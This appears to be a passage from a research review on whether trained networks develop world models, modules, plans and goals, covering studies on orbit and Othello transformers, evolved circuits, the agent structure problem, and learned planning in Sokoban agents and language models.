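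Belief states are harder to find in ordinary text because nobody knows the true hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by hiding a known variable in realistic writing, and reports that the model tracks the belief about it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) used lists of random numbers and found that Llama 3.2 encodes its estimate of their distribution along curved surfaces, which a single linear function may describe badly. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model's activity without choosing a hidden variable in advance. Only one of the groups of features it examined had support from both prediction and intervention.

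### Accurate predictions without the expected model

Other networks predict very well without learning what researchers hoped they would. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet, to see whether it would generalize according to Newton's law.

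It did not. The formulas that best described its predicted forces were nonsense and differed for each sample of solar systems. Three of the five didn't include the planet's distance from its sun.

Part of this failure fits Nayebi's remark about distinctions that an agent's goals never test. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, the planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. A heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path while being subject to very different forces, so a network doesn't need to tell them apart to predict their paths. But this can't explain why the formulas left out distance, which can be determined from the path.

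*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the trouble to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

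What the transformers then learned depended on how much of the orbit they were given. With the last 100 positions, a linear function could recover the size and shape of the ellipse from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with an R² of only about 0.9. With only the last two positions, it recovered the forces better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999. Two points aren't enough to fit an ellipse, so the network has to compute the planet's acceleration. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so selecting for accuracy would favour it over the one that represented forces.

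Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network to predict moves from the record of a game, and about 90 percent or more of the networks' top predictions were legal. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often recovered only enough to determine the legal next moves. In these cases, it got some squares wrong, but the reconstructed board had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

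They also gave board positions random labels and checked whether a network gave the same answer after different games that reached the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one with no previous training scored 0.708. By this measure, training on Othello did not make the transformer more likely to base its answers on the board position.

This doesn't contradict the memory theorem. Two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later, so a network with limited memory has to distinguish them to keep playing legally. But it may store that distinction in a form it doesn't readily use for a new task, and the theorem doesn't cover how easily an agent can reuse a distinction.

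The clearest experiment on untested distinctions is in Detkov and Thomson's *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026). Their simplest world has 1,024 states and two actions, left and right, each of which undoes the other. They removed a tenth of one action's transitions from the training data. A network could still infer the missing transitions from the other action. For example, if left leads from state 7 to state 3, right must lead from 3 back to 7.

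Networks trained to predict each next state learned every transition they saw but got fewer than 1 percent of those missing from their training data right. Larger networks and longer training didn't help. The missing transitions were 5 percent of the total, so a network could get almost all of them wrong and still average about 95 percent accuracy.

Detkov and Thomson then trained networks on the same paths but hid the states in between, so a network had to predict where "left, then right" leads given only the starting state. These networks got an average of 96 percent of the missing transitions right across three kinds of rule, although neither kind of training had tested them on any of these transitions.

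A linear model suggests why. It represents each state *s* by a vector *x*ₛ and each action *a* by a matrix *M*ₐ, and another matrix *U* turns the product *M*ₐ*x*ₛ into a prediction. Training on single steps fixes only *UM*ₐ*x*ₛ. For any invertible matrix *G*, we can replace every *M*ₐ by *GM*ₐ and *U* by *UG*⁻¹ without changing any prediction. Single-step training therefore doesn't require the matrix for right to undo the matrix for left.

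When the middle state is hidden, the network has to apply the second matrix to the result of the first. This pushes *M*ₐ*x*ₛ toward the vector of the state that the action reaches. When they are equal, going left and then right returns the vector to where it started. If this happens from enough states, the left and right matrices must undo each other everywhere, which gives the missing transitions.

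A selection theorem therefore sets a minimum on what a successful network must distinguish. Whether the network learns more depends on inductive bias, which here changed completely with how the researchers presented the same data. The effect was similar in realistic settings. In world models of scanned homes, hiding the intermediate observations raised accuracy on the missing transitions from 13 to 66 percent. In language models trained further on articles about how people are related, a similar change raised accuracy from 0 to 81 percent for rules such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent".

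Even with the better method, networks had trouble with long chains of inference. In a world where the order of two actions doesn't matter, networks trained on pairs of actions recovered 95 percent of the missing transitions that followed directly from the data, 49 percent of those that depended on another missing transition, and 15 percent of those that required a third step. Training on paths of four actions helped, but networks trained with either method didn't learn that repeating one action a few times can lead back to the start.

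These gaps can make a world model worse than a list of known transitions. Detkov and Thomson chose goals in a scanned home so that the shortest routes to them all crossed missing transitions. A planner that used only the transitions in the training data failed to reach 4 percent of the goals. A planner that searched a world model trained on single steps failed to reach 40 percent, because it followed routes that didn't exist.

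## Modularity from changing goals and costly connections

The theorems about hidden states establish the minimum distinctions a network's memory must preserve, but a network could store them in separate components or mix them together. Wentworth expected evolved agents to keep their world model, their goals and their search for good actions in separate modules. If trained networks had this structure, researchers could look for the part that holds the goals and inspect or change it without disturbing the rest. Biologists have long tried to explain why evolution produces separate parts, and most research on selection for modularity builds on their work.

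### Connections, functions and information

A system is modular if it has parts that interact much more within themselves than with one another. In a neural network, this could mean that the neurons form clusters, with many connections inside each cluster and few between them. It could also mean that the parts have separate functions, so that damaging one part impairs one ability and leaves the others intact. Or the parts might hold separate information, such as facts about a kettle in one and facts about a door in another.

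A network can be modular in one of these senses but not in the others. For example, two clusters that are connected only at the output might each do half the work of every task.

Biologists usually measure the clustering of connections with a score called Q. For a given division of the network into modules, it is

Q = Σ ( *l*ₛ/*L* − (*d*ₛ/2*L*)² )

where *L* is the total number of connections, *l*ₛ is the number inside module *s*, and *d*ₛ is the number of connection ends attached to nodes in *s*. The subtracted term is the share of connections we would expect to find inside the module if all the ends were joined at random. A network's modularity is its highest Q over all possible divisions.

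Suppose six nodes form two triangles joined by a single connection. There are seven connections, three inside each triangle, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or 0.36. If every node is connected to every other, no division into modules has a Q above zero.

Q was designed for simple networks of links and can mislead when applied to neural networks. It counts two strong connections as interactions even if they cancel each other out, and it counts a connection to a unit that never becomes active, even though that connection carries no information.

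### Goals that share sub-problems

Wentworth's essay *Evolution of Modularity* starts by observing that organisms are visibly modular. For example, biologists can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating specific genes. But genetic algorithms, programs that repeatedly copy, mutate and select candidate designs, usually produce designs that aren't modular.

In 2005 the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that organisms are more modular than the solutions genetic algorithms find because the goals are different. Programmers usually give a genetic algorithm one fixed goal, while an organism's environment keeps changing but many of the sub-problems stay the same.

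They tested this by evolving circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. Each circuit received four bits, *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*. One goal was to detect whether *x* differs from *y* and *z* differs from *w*. The other goal replaced "and" with "or". Circuits that evolved under a fixed goal were not modular. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits developed one module for comparing *x* with *y*, another for comparing *z* with *w*, and a small final part that combined the two results.

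Comparing two bits takes four NAND gates. Combining the results of two comparisons takes two more gates for "and", or three for "or". A modular circuit of ten or eleven gates can therefore adapt to the new goal by changing only the last two or three. In a non-modular circuit, changing any gate may disrupt both comparisons. Whenever the goal switches, the circuits that need the fewest mutations recover first and leave the most descendants.

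Kashtan and Alon reported the same effect in small neural networks that looked for patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina". The goal alternated between finding a pattern on both sides and finding one on at least one side.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later studied changing goals in a model simple enough to solve exactly (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009). Their work is the closest thing to a theorem about changing goals. A small linear example shows how such a result can arise.

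Suppose a network's output is *ax* + *by*, and the goal is to output 1 when *x* and *y* are both 1. Any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 achieve this. Gradient descent starting from zero raises both weights equally until each is ½, so the output depends on both inputs. Suppose the goal then changes to outputting 1 when *x* is 1 and *y* is −1, which requires *a* − *b* = 1. Training moves the weights to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the output now depends only on *x*. These weights also satisfy the old goal, so switching back to it doesn't change them.

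In this example, switching goals helps only because it adds a constraint, and training on both goals at once would give the same weights. An added constraint can't explain Kashtan and Alon's circuits, because no single circuit can compute both "and" and "or". Their result depends on selection for circuits that can change quickly.

The effect is also unreliable. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network. In the simulated gene networks of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, alternating targets didn't increase modularity at any setting tested. According to *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, modular designs are also usually less optimal than non-modular ones, so a process that perfected a design for one fixed goal would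 tend to eliminate modular designs.

### A price on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalised networks for having more connections. Nerve fibres use material and energy, and long ones delay signals, so natural selection probably favours brains with less wiring.

Their networks had to find patterns on both halves of the same kind of retina. In one set of 50 runs, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible images a network classified correctly. In another 50, selection also favoured networks with a low sum of squared connection lengths, although connection length affected selection only a quarter of the time. Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations.

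| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one node that solves the left half and one that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of images classified correctly | 98% | 100% |

To find out why, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, including many that weren't modular, so selection for performance alone gives modular networks no advantage. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular, because the task doesn't require combining information from the left and right pixels until the last step.

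This result required selection. The networks did not become modular when mutations were instead ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one.

The modular networks also adapted much faster. When the goal changed from "both sides" to "either side", networks that had evolved with a connection cost typically needed 3 generations to perform perfectly again, and the others needed 65. For the opposite change, they needed 12 and 222.5 generations, respectively. Clune and colleagues agree that the best non-modular design may outperform the best modular one, but evolution has to find the design first, and their modular networks had fewer connections to get right.

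The study also found that a connection cost increased Q on a task with no natural left and right parts, in which the networks had to detect whether any four pixels across the whole retina were on. A high Q therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has divided its task into separate functions, because sparse networks tend to be more clustered regardless of the task.

### The search for a theorem

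In 2022 Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague posting as Avery set out to find selection theorems for modularity, with Wentworth as their mentor. They hoped to specify when modularity arises in any selected system, whether evolution or gradient descent produces the system.

The team first defined a change of goal as modular if one network does well at the old goal, another does well at the new one, and the two networks differ only within a single module. A commenter pointed out, and the team conceded, that this definition makes almost every change modular. If a network can perform either task with a tenth of its parameters, we can put the entire calculation in that tenth and leave the other parameters unchanged.

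They argued that modular changes should select for modular networks because modularity makes the search easier. If the part that has to change contains a tenth of the parameters, training has to search only a tenth as many dimensions. But the argument doesn't rule out that a non-modular network might happen to need an even smaller change.

The team then tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment. Like the original, their version used an evolutionary algorithm, not gradient descent, but it chose parents in a simpler way. The networks were not modular under either fixed or alternating goals, at any mutation rate, population size or selection strategy they tried. They did not repeat the experiment with logic circuits.

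This result doesn't refute the original one. Clune and colleagues also alternated goals on the retina task, and at the best rate of change this produced about as much modularity as a connection cost did. But a general law of selection should not depend so much on the details of the algorithm.

The team suspected that the repeated switching was the cause. If the same two goals keep alternating, selection can favour a non-modular network that switches easily between those two but would adapt badly to any other. They proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set of goals that share the same sub-problems, so that no network could become specialised for a particular switch.

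A reader tried a version of this with gradient descent. The networks saw two handwritten digits side by side. Some always learned to add the digits, *x* + *y*, while others learned *ax* + *by*, with *a* and *b* changing during training. The reader then replaced one digit and measured the relative change in the network's internal activity. A network that handled the digits separately should change less. The average change was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals. This is some evidence that varied goals matter under gradient descent, but it comes from about four runs of each kind, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure.

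Measuring modularity became a large part of the project. The team wanted a score based on the information that parts of a network exchange. The obvious candidate was mutual information, but it measures only how well the state of one part predicts the state of another. Suppose a network counts the ducks in a picture with one set of units and the shadows with another. Many of the shadows belong to ducks, so the two counts are correlated even if the two sets of units never interact. The team proposed setting one part's activity artificially and measuring how another part responds, which would detect only causal influence. They had tested this idea only on a simple thought experiment with coin tosses.

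The project produced no theorem about when selection leads to modules. Bushnaq and others later proved that some forms of degeneracy, where many settings of the weights give the same loss, are linked to sparse interactions between a network's features. That result may help researchers find modules in a trained network, but it doesn't show that training creates them.

### Separate tasks, mixed memory

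Nayebi does prove a result called "informational modularity". Suppose the tests fall into separate blocks. For example, half of a robot's tests might concern the kettle in the cupboard and the other half the museum's side door. For block *i*, let *p*ᵢ be its share of the tests, and let *a*ᵢ be the chance that two histories leave the same memory although a random test from the block calls for opposite confident bets. The corollary states that

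*a*ᵢ ≤ 2δ / (*p*ᵢ × c(γ))

where δ is the average regret and c(γ) is the constant from the inequality that links regret to wrong bets.

The overall regret is the weighted average of the regrets in each block, so the regret within block *i* is at most δ/*p*ᵢ. Applying the memory theorem to that block alone then proves the bound.

With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, *a*ᵢ is at most 0.15/*p*ᵢ. This bound is 0.30 for two equal blocks. For ten, it is 1.5, which is uninformative because *a*ᵢ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing that *a*ᵢ is at most 0.15 in each of ten equal blocks requires an average regret of at most 0.005.

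Even a regret of zero wouldn't force the memory to have separate parts. Let *u* be 1 if the kettle is in the cupboard and 0 if not, and let *v* be 1 if the door is locked and 0 if not. A robot with a modular memory stores *u* in one cell and *v* in another. A robot with a mixed memory stores *u* + *v* in one cell and *u* − *v* in the other. Both robots can distinguish all four situations and bet perfectly, so both satisfy the corollary. But if we erase the first cell, the modular robot loses information only about the kettle, while the mixed robot loses information about both.

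The blocks don't have to correspond to anything in the world, either. The corollary still applies if we assign each test to a block by tossing a coin, although we wouldn't expect a memory to have separate parts for those two blocks.

The corollary guarantees only that the memory keeps the distinctions each block needs, so "informational" is accurate but "modularity" is misleading. Nayebi lists modular specialization among the "inevitable structural consequences of task competence", which doesn't follow from the corollary. It doesn't follow from Nayebi's result about agreement between two agents either, because that result identifies their memories only up to an invertible recoding, and the mixed memory is an invertible recoding of the modular one.

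### Modules in trained networks

Early evidence from trained networks was inconsistent. Around 2020, Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and colleagues grouped the units of image classifiers by the strength of their connections. Many of the networks were more clustered than copies with shuffled weights. But the method ignored biases, the adjustable numbers that help determine whether a unit responds. Filan later said that when the researchers used a different measure, they found no more modularity than chance would produce.

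In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues looked for parts of a network with separate functions by finding which weights the network needed for each sub-task. The networks they studied generally failed to reuse a part that had learned an operation when the same operation was needed elsewhere.

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues published the clearest evidence that performance doesn't determine structure. They compared small networks that draw a picture by turning the coordinates of each point into a colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and the site mutated the networks that drew them. The researchers trained the others by gradient descent to draw the same final images, such as a skull.

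The Picbreeder network and the trained network produced matching images but had different internal structures. Every unit in such a network produces its own image, so the researchers could see what each one contributed. In the Picbreeder network, units corresponded to recognizable aspects of the skull, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the skull in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation", because pieces of one idea are scattered across the network and mixed with pieces of others.

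A theorem that starts only from a network's outputs could not have distinguished these networks. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, because the networks also developed under different conditions. Picbreeder networks started small and grew, people selected them by eye, and their goals changed whenever a visitor noticed something new. The trained networks were fitted to one fixed picture, and being able to change it gave them no advantage in training. It is still a hypothesis that large models are equally fractured inside.

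Language models show some separation of functions. In a 2025 paper, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues identified the units in 18 language models that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words. Switching off these units badly damaged performance on language tasks, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen units did not. They found similar groups for reasoning and social understanding in only some of the models. These experiments show that some units are specialized, but those units may still be connected to everything else.

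Researchers find much less separation when they look at the connections. In 2025, Satvik Golechha and colleagues reported that clusters in ordinary trained models were heavily interconnected. Adding a penalty on connections between clusters made their networks more modular.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set a stricter limit the same year by training small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. The part of the network needed for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark, was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with a similar loss. Small circuits are easier to understand, though circuits for different tasks may still overlap. This is the closest test in language models of Clune's idea that penalizing connections simplifies a network. It also suggests that ordinary training doesn't impose a comparable penalty.

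### What gradient descent favours

The usual penalty on large weights, called weight decay, looks at first like a connection cost, but it can be completely indifferent to modularity.

A linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs can copy *x* to one output and *y* to the other in at least two ways. A modular network sends each input through its own hidden unit, using four connections of weight 1. A mixed network puts 0.71(*x* + *y*) in one hidden unit and 0.71(*x* − *y*) in the other. Adding the two hidden values and multiplying by 0.71 recovers *x*, and subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by 0.71 recovers *y*. The mixed network uses eight connections, each with weight 0.71 or −0.71.

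| | Modular | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.7 |

The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so changing the goals can't favour one over the other unless it also changes how easily they adapt. Weight decay can't favour either one. A penalty on the number of connections or on their absolute size would favour the modular network. Most real networks are not linear, which removes the exact tie, but nobody has proved that nonlinearity favours modules.

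Modularity also depends on how mutations change the strength of connections. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply a connection's strength by a random number with mutations that add a random number to it. Under multiplication, a connection near zero stays near zero, so connections that the goal doesn't need tend to disappear. If the goal requires particular groups of inputs to affect particular groups of outputs, the network becomes modular. Adding random numbers does not have this effect, because a weak connection drifts as quickly as a strong one.

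Gradient descent updates weights by addition, and the size of each step doesn't depend directly on the size of the weight, so a useless connection is not kept near zero. Networks with several layers are a partial exception. If a signal passes through two weights in a row, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a path on which both are tiny grows slowly. This may favour sparse solutions when training starts from very small weights, but sparse solutions are not always modular.

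So no existing theorem shows that gradient descent will produce separate modules just because a network performs well. The exactly solved models depend on particular goals and particular kinds of mutation, and the clearest modules appeared in experiments that explicitly penalized connections. An engineer who wants a network with a separate part for its goals will probably have to design the training to favor that separation.

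## Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

Even if training doesn't produce separate modules in general, it might produce them in systems that act like agents. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Altair's research group, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has defined its terms well enough to prove or refute it.

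Thomas Kwa posed a version of the problem in 2022 and offered $5,000 for a solution. The premise is that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states, as a courier gets parcels to the right house whatever the traffic. The hoped-for conclusion is that the system contains a world model and a search process with high probability, approaching 1 as models get larger or selection gets stronger.

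Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) explains what would count as a solution. The search process has to accept a fairly broad range of goals and return a plan that does well on the one it receives, but it doesn't have to try every action in turn. The world model has to take in observations and answer the search process's queries. Both must be real modules. For the search process, this means that once we know what passes between it and the rest of the system, we should learn nothing more about the rest from its inner workings.

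The coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem do not meet this standard, because they only concern behaviour. Proofs that a policy encodes a world model do not meet it either. Wentworth also rules out frameworks in which the environment has no hidden state, which excludes the setting that Richens and colleagues used.

The word "robustly" matters a lot. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a thermostat pursues its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will leave it running forever. In the comments under Wentworth's post, Alex Flint gave the example of a virus, which can make a whole population cough without any world model. Adam Jermyn replied that people become immune or invent vaccines, so a virus that doesn't evolve can't keep the population coughing. A virus that does evolve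 is a harder case, and neither of them was sure whether natural selection has a world model.

### The lookup table

The obvious counterexample is a larger version of the delivery robot's table, with a row for every possible history of observations. Such a table could match any agent's behaviour without modelling or searching anything.

The table's size is a problem, because *k* possible observations at each step give *k*^*T* histories of length *T*, and each history needs its own row.

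| Possible observations | Steps | Rows for histories of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 10 | 20 | 10^20 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 1.25 × 10^14 |

The last row roughly describes a language model that has read three pieces of text from a vocabulary of 50,000. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights can store 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even if every observation and every action is a single bit, a lookup table of that size covers only the first 42 steps, and doubling the size of the network adds one more.

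This count assumes that every history can occur. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, each environment produces only one history. A table for 1,000 fixed mazes of 100 steps each therefore needs at most 100,000 rows, which is tiny. So a size limit rules out tables only when the tasks are long and also varied or unpredictable.

Garrabrant didn't regard the table as a direct counterexample, because it may take an agent to find a good table. In a longer version of his conjecture, the agent-like architecture must be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. This version is easier to defend but much less useful to someone inspecting a network, because the agent-like part could be the training process.

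### Performance against description length

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, makes the limit on size a premise. Each policy π runs for *t* steps in every environment of some class. Its performance over all of them is perf(π, *t*), and the length of its description is len(π). Altair then keeps only the policies that are both good and short:

POL(*t*, *r*, *n*) = { π : perf(π, *t*) ≥ *r* and len(π) ≤ *n* }

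A policy that survives can't be a giant table, so it must be a compressed version of one, and the hope is that the compressed version looks like an agent. The limit *n* must be at least the length of an actual agent's description, or there may be no good policies left.

To state the result he wants, Altair replaces *r* with δ, the shortfall from ideal performance, and imagines a function "struct" that rates a policy's agent structure from 0 to 1. A lookup table might score 0 and an ideal agent 1. The theorem would say that every surviving policy satisfies

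struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*)

where ε ideally shrinks to zero as the runs get longer and the shortfall gets smaller. Anyone who knew a network's size, running time and score could then calculate the least agent structure it must have.

Only the counting part of this argument is proved. There are 2^1024 ways to assign one of two actions to each of the 1,024 histories in the first row of the table above, but fewer than 2^1001 descriptions of at most 1,000 bits. A limit of 1,000 bits therefore excludes all but about one in eight million of these policies. The count doesn't show what internal structure the remaining policies have. Altair leaves "struct" undefined, writes that "this is still not a conjecture", and would find a disproof just as exciting as a proof.

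It's easy to find short policies that aren't agents. Altair's own example is the rule "stay against the left wall", which solves any maze that has no loops. That rule would fail if the range of environments were wide enough, but nobody has shown that every collection of such rules would fail too.

Description length also ignores computing time. A program that plays chess by searching every possible game to the end fits on a page, but it would take far too long to choose its first move. A trained network has to produce each output after a fixed number of layers, so it may do better with thousands of stored rules of thumb than with a short, slow search. Gradient descent doesn't look for the shortest description either. Engineers fix the number of weights in advance, usually at far more than the shortest good policy would need.

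Even a system that plans may not have separate parts for modelling the world and for planning. Flint describes an algorithm that starts with some plan, repeatedly samples possible models of the world, and adjusts the plan to suit each one. Models that fit the data better get more weight. Suppose the data make it three times as likely that a bridge is open as that it is closed. The open-bridge models then have three times as much influence on the plan, but the algorithm never stores the belief that the bridge is 75 percent likely to be open. It should eventually reach the same plan as an agent that does store this belief. Flint notes that the algorithm would generally need more computation than such an agent, and that a proof that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning would be very interesting. That seems like the right thing to try to prove, since an assumption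 about efficiency at least bears directly on whether the two are separate.

### Powerful systems that are not agents

The conjecture could be true without covering the systems people care about. DragonGod doubted the word "agent" because of base language models, which are powerful after pretraining alone but don't fit the usual picture of an agent. We can even describe a calculator as an agent, but doing so doesn't help us predict what it will do.

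DragonGod would rather prove theorems about the products of optimization in general. "Constructor theorems" would derive the properties of whatever optimization for a given objective produces, and "artifact theorems" would identify the objectives that could have produced a given kind of product. Judging by its title, *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves something close to a constructor theorem.

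The objection is fair, but a theorem that covers all of DragonGod's examples of products can't establish much about world models or goals unless it assumes something about the objective. Those examples include the human brain, the quicksort algorithm and the number 1.41421356237, which Newton's method produces as an approximation to the square root of 2. If the assumed objective is to achieve varied goals over many steps, the question is again the agent structure problem.

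Developers also have reasons to choose objectives like that. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that act will outcompete systems that only answer questions, in both what they accomplish and how intelligent they are. A language model trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks resembles an agent much more than its base model did, because its training rewarded it for bringing about results.

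Even a base model might contain some search. Wentworth argued that varied environments favour systems that do their own searching, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies similar reasoning to next-word prediction. Researchers call a trained model that does its own optimization a mesa-optimizer. We can check whether training produces mesa-optimizers by looking inside trained models.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

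The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. It had no built-in model of the game or search algorithm.

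The network stores 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers, and updates them three times before every move. Bush and colleagues trained linear readouts to predict, from one square's numbers, which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if ever. Similar readouts predicted how the agent would next step onto the square, and both kinds worked far better than readouts from the board itself. Plotted together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and some changed course after running into a problem.

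The researchers then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long one as planned.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long walk | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Same, with a random change of similar size | 34% | 30% | 28% |
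| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Same, with a random change of similar size | 32% | 31% | 4% |

So the agent uses these plans to act. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five moves before starting, the plans got better, as we would expect from a search with more time to run. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as the plans appeared.

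*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the algorithm in another network of this type. Some of the network's numbers stand for "a box on this square will go right", and others stand for the other directions. One set of weights extends a planned path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. At an obstacle, the numbers turn negative, and the same weights carry the negative values back along the path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

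The network has 96 of these sets of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them hold paths. Wiping the path channels' memory between steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

This is very good evidence of learned search, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist. The network also has part of a world model, because its path-extending weights encode where each push moves a box. It has something like a goal too, since the backward paths begin at the targets. This goal differs slightly from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, because the network doesn't record how long a path is. It usually picks shorter paths only because they connect first, and the researchers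 used this to make it take a longer one.

But these parts are not the modules Wentworth asked for, because the same weights encode how boxes move and carry out the search. We couldn't replace the world model and leave the search alone. The search also works only for getting boxes onto targets. And the network's design made this kind of planning easy to learn, because it has a place for every square and updates its state repeatedly before each move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more ordinary network, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

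### Maps, plans and goals in language models

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar structure in GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal, one move at a time. It chose an optimal move 97 percent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 percent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, but the model picked up a useless key in 17 percent of runs.

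The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The network got about 70 percent of squares right, and typically placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against the reconstructed map, and found that 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

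This is weaker evidence than it seems for an agent acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs, because a blurry map will make some wrong moves look right by accident. Averaged over grid sizes, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, at 87 percent against 83.

A second readout predicted the model's next moves. Before the model had reasoned in text, the readout predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases. Random guessing would do so in 0.1 percent, but it is a weak baseline because walkers often repeat the same move. After the reasoning, the readout's accuracy on the next move rose from 42 to 66 percent, but its accuracy on sequences of five or more moves fell.

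This evidence supports the claim that the model has a rough map and a rough plan, in the informational sense. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer, the model's behaviour didn't change. They had to alter every layer at once to change it, so nobody yet knows whether the model uses the map they decoded. The whole grid was also in the prompt, so the model could have taken the information from there again.

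In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word and to prepare for it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" because it already represents "accountant". Decoding a future output from a model isn't enough to show planning, because the outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 are predictable even though it doesn't plan.

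Of the five Qwen-3 models studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them helped a model choose "an" when it had failed to. This is real planning, but only one word ahead. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance but showed little sign of building the line towards it. These models are small by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that larger ones plan further ahead.

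The best evidence for goals comes from *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), in which Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues gave a coding model with 32 billion weights lists of two to four small programming jobs, such as checking for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text, whose combined output encodes the next job. More than 90 percent of the time, they could turn this output into a correct description of the job three tokens (pieces of text) before the model began writing code for it. Another language model graded the descriptions and gave credit for partial matches.

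The researchers also copied the encoding from a Python program into a C++ one. In up to 96 percent of cases, the model then wrote C++ code for the copied job. The encoding therefore specifies what to do but not how to do it, which is a large part of what we mean by a goal. It isn't confined to one module, though. Cutting the 122 heads off from the instructions did little harm, and performance fell sharply only when the researchers cut off 250.

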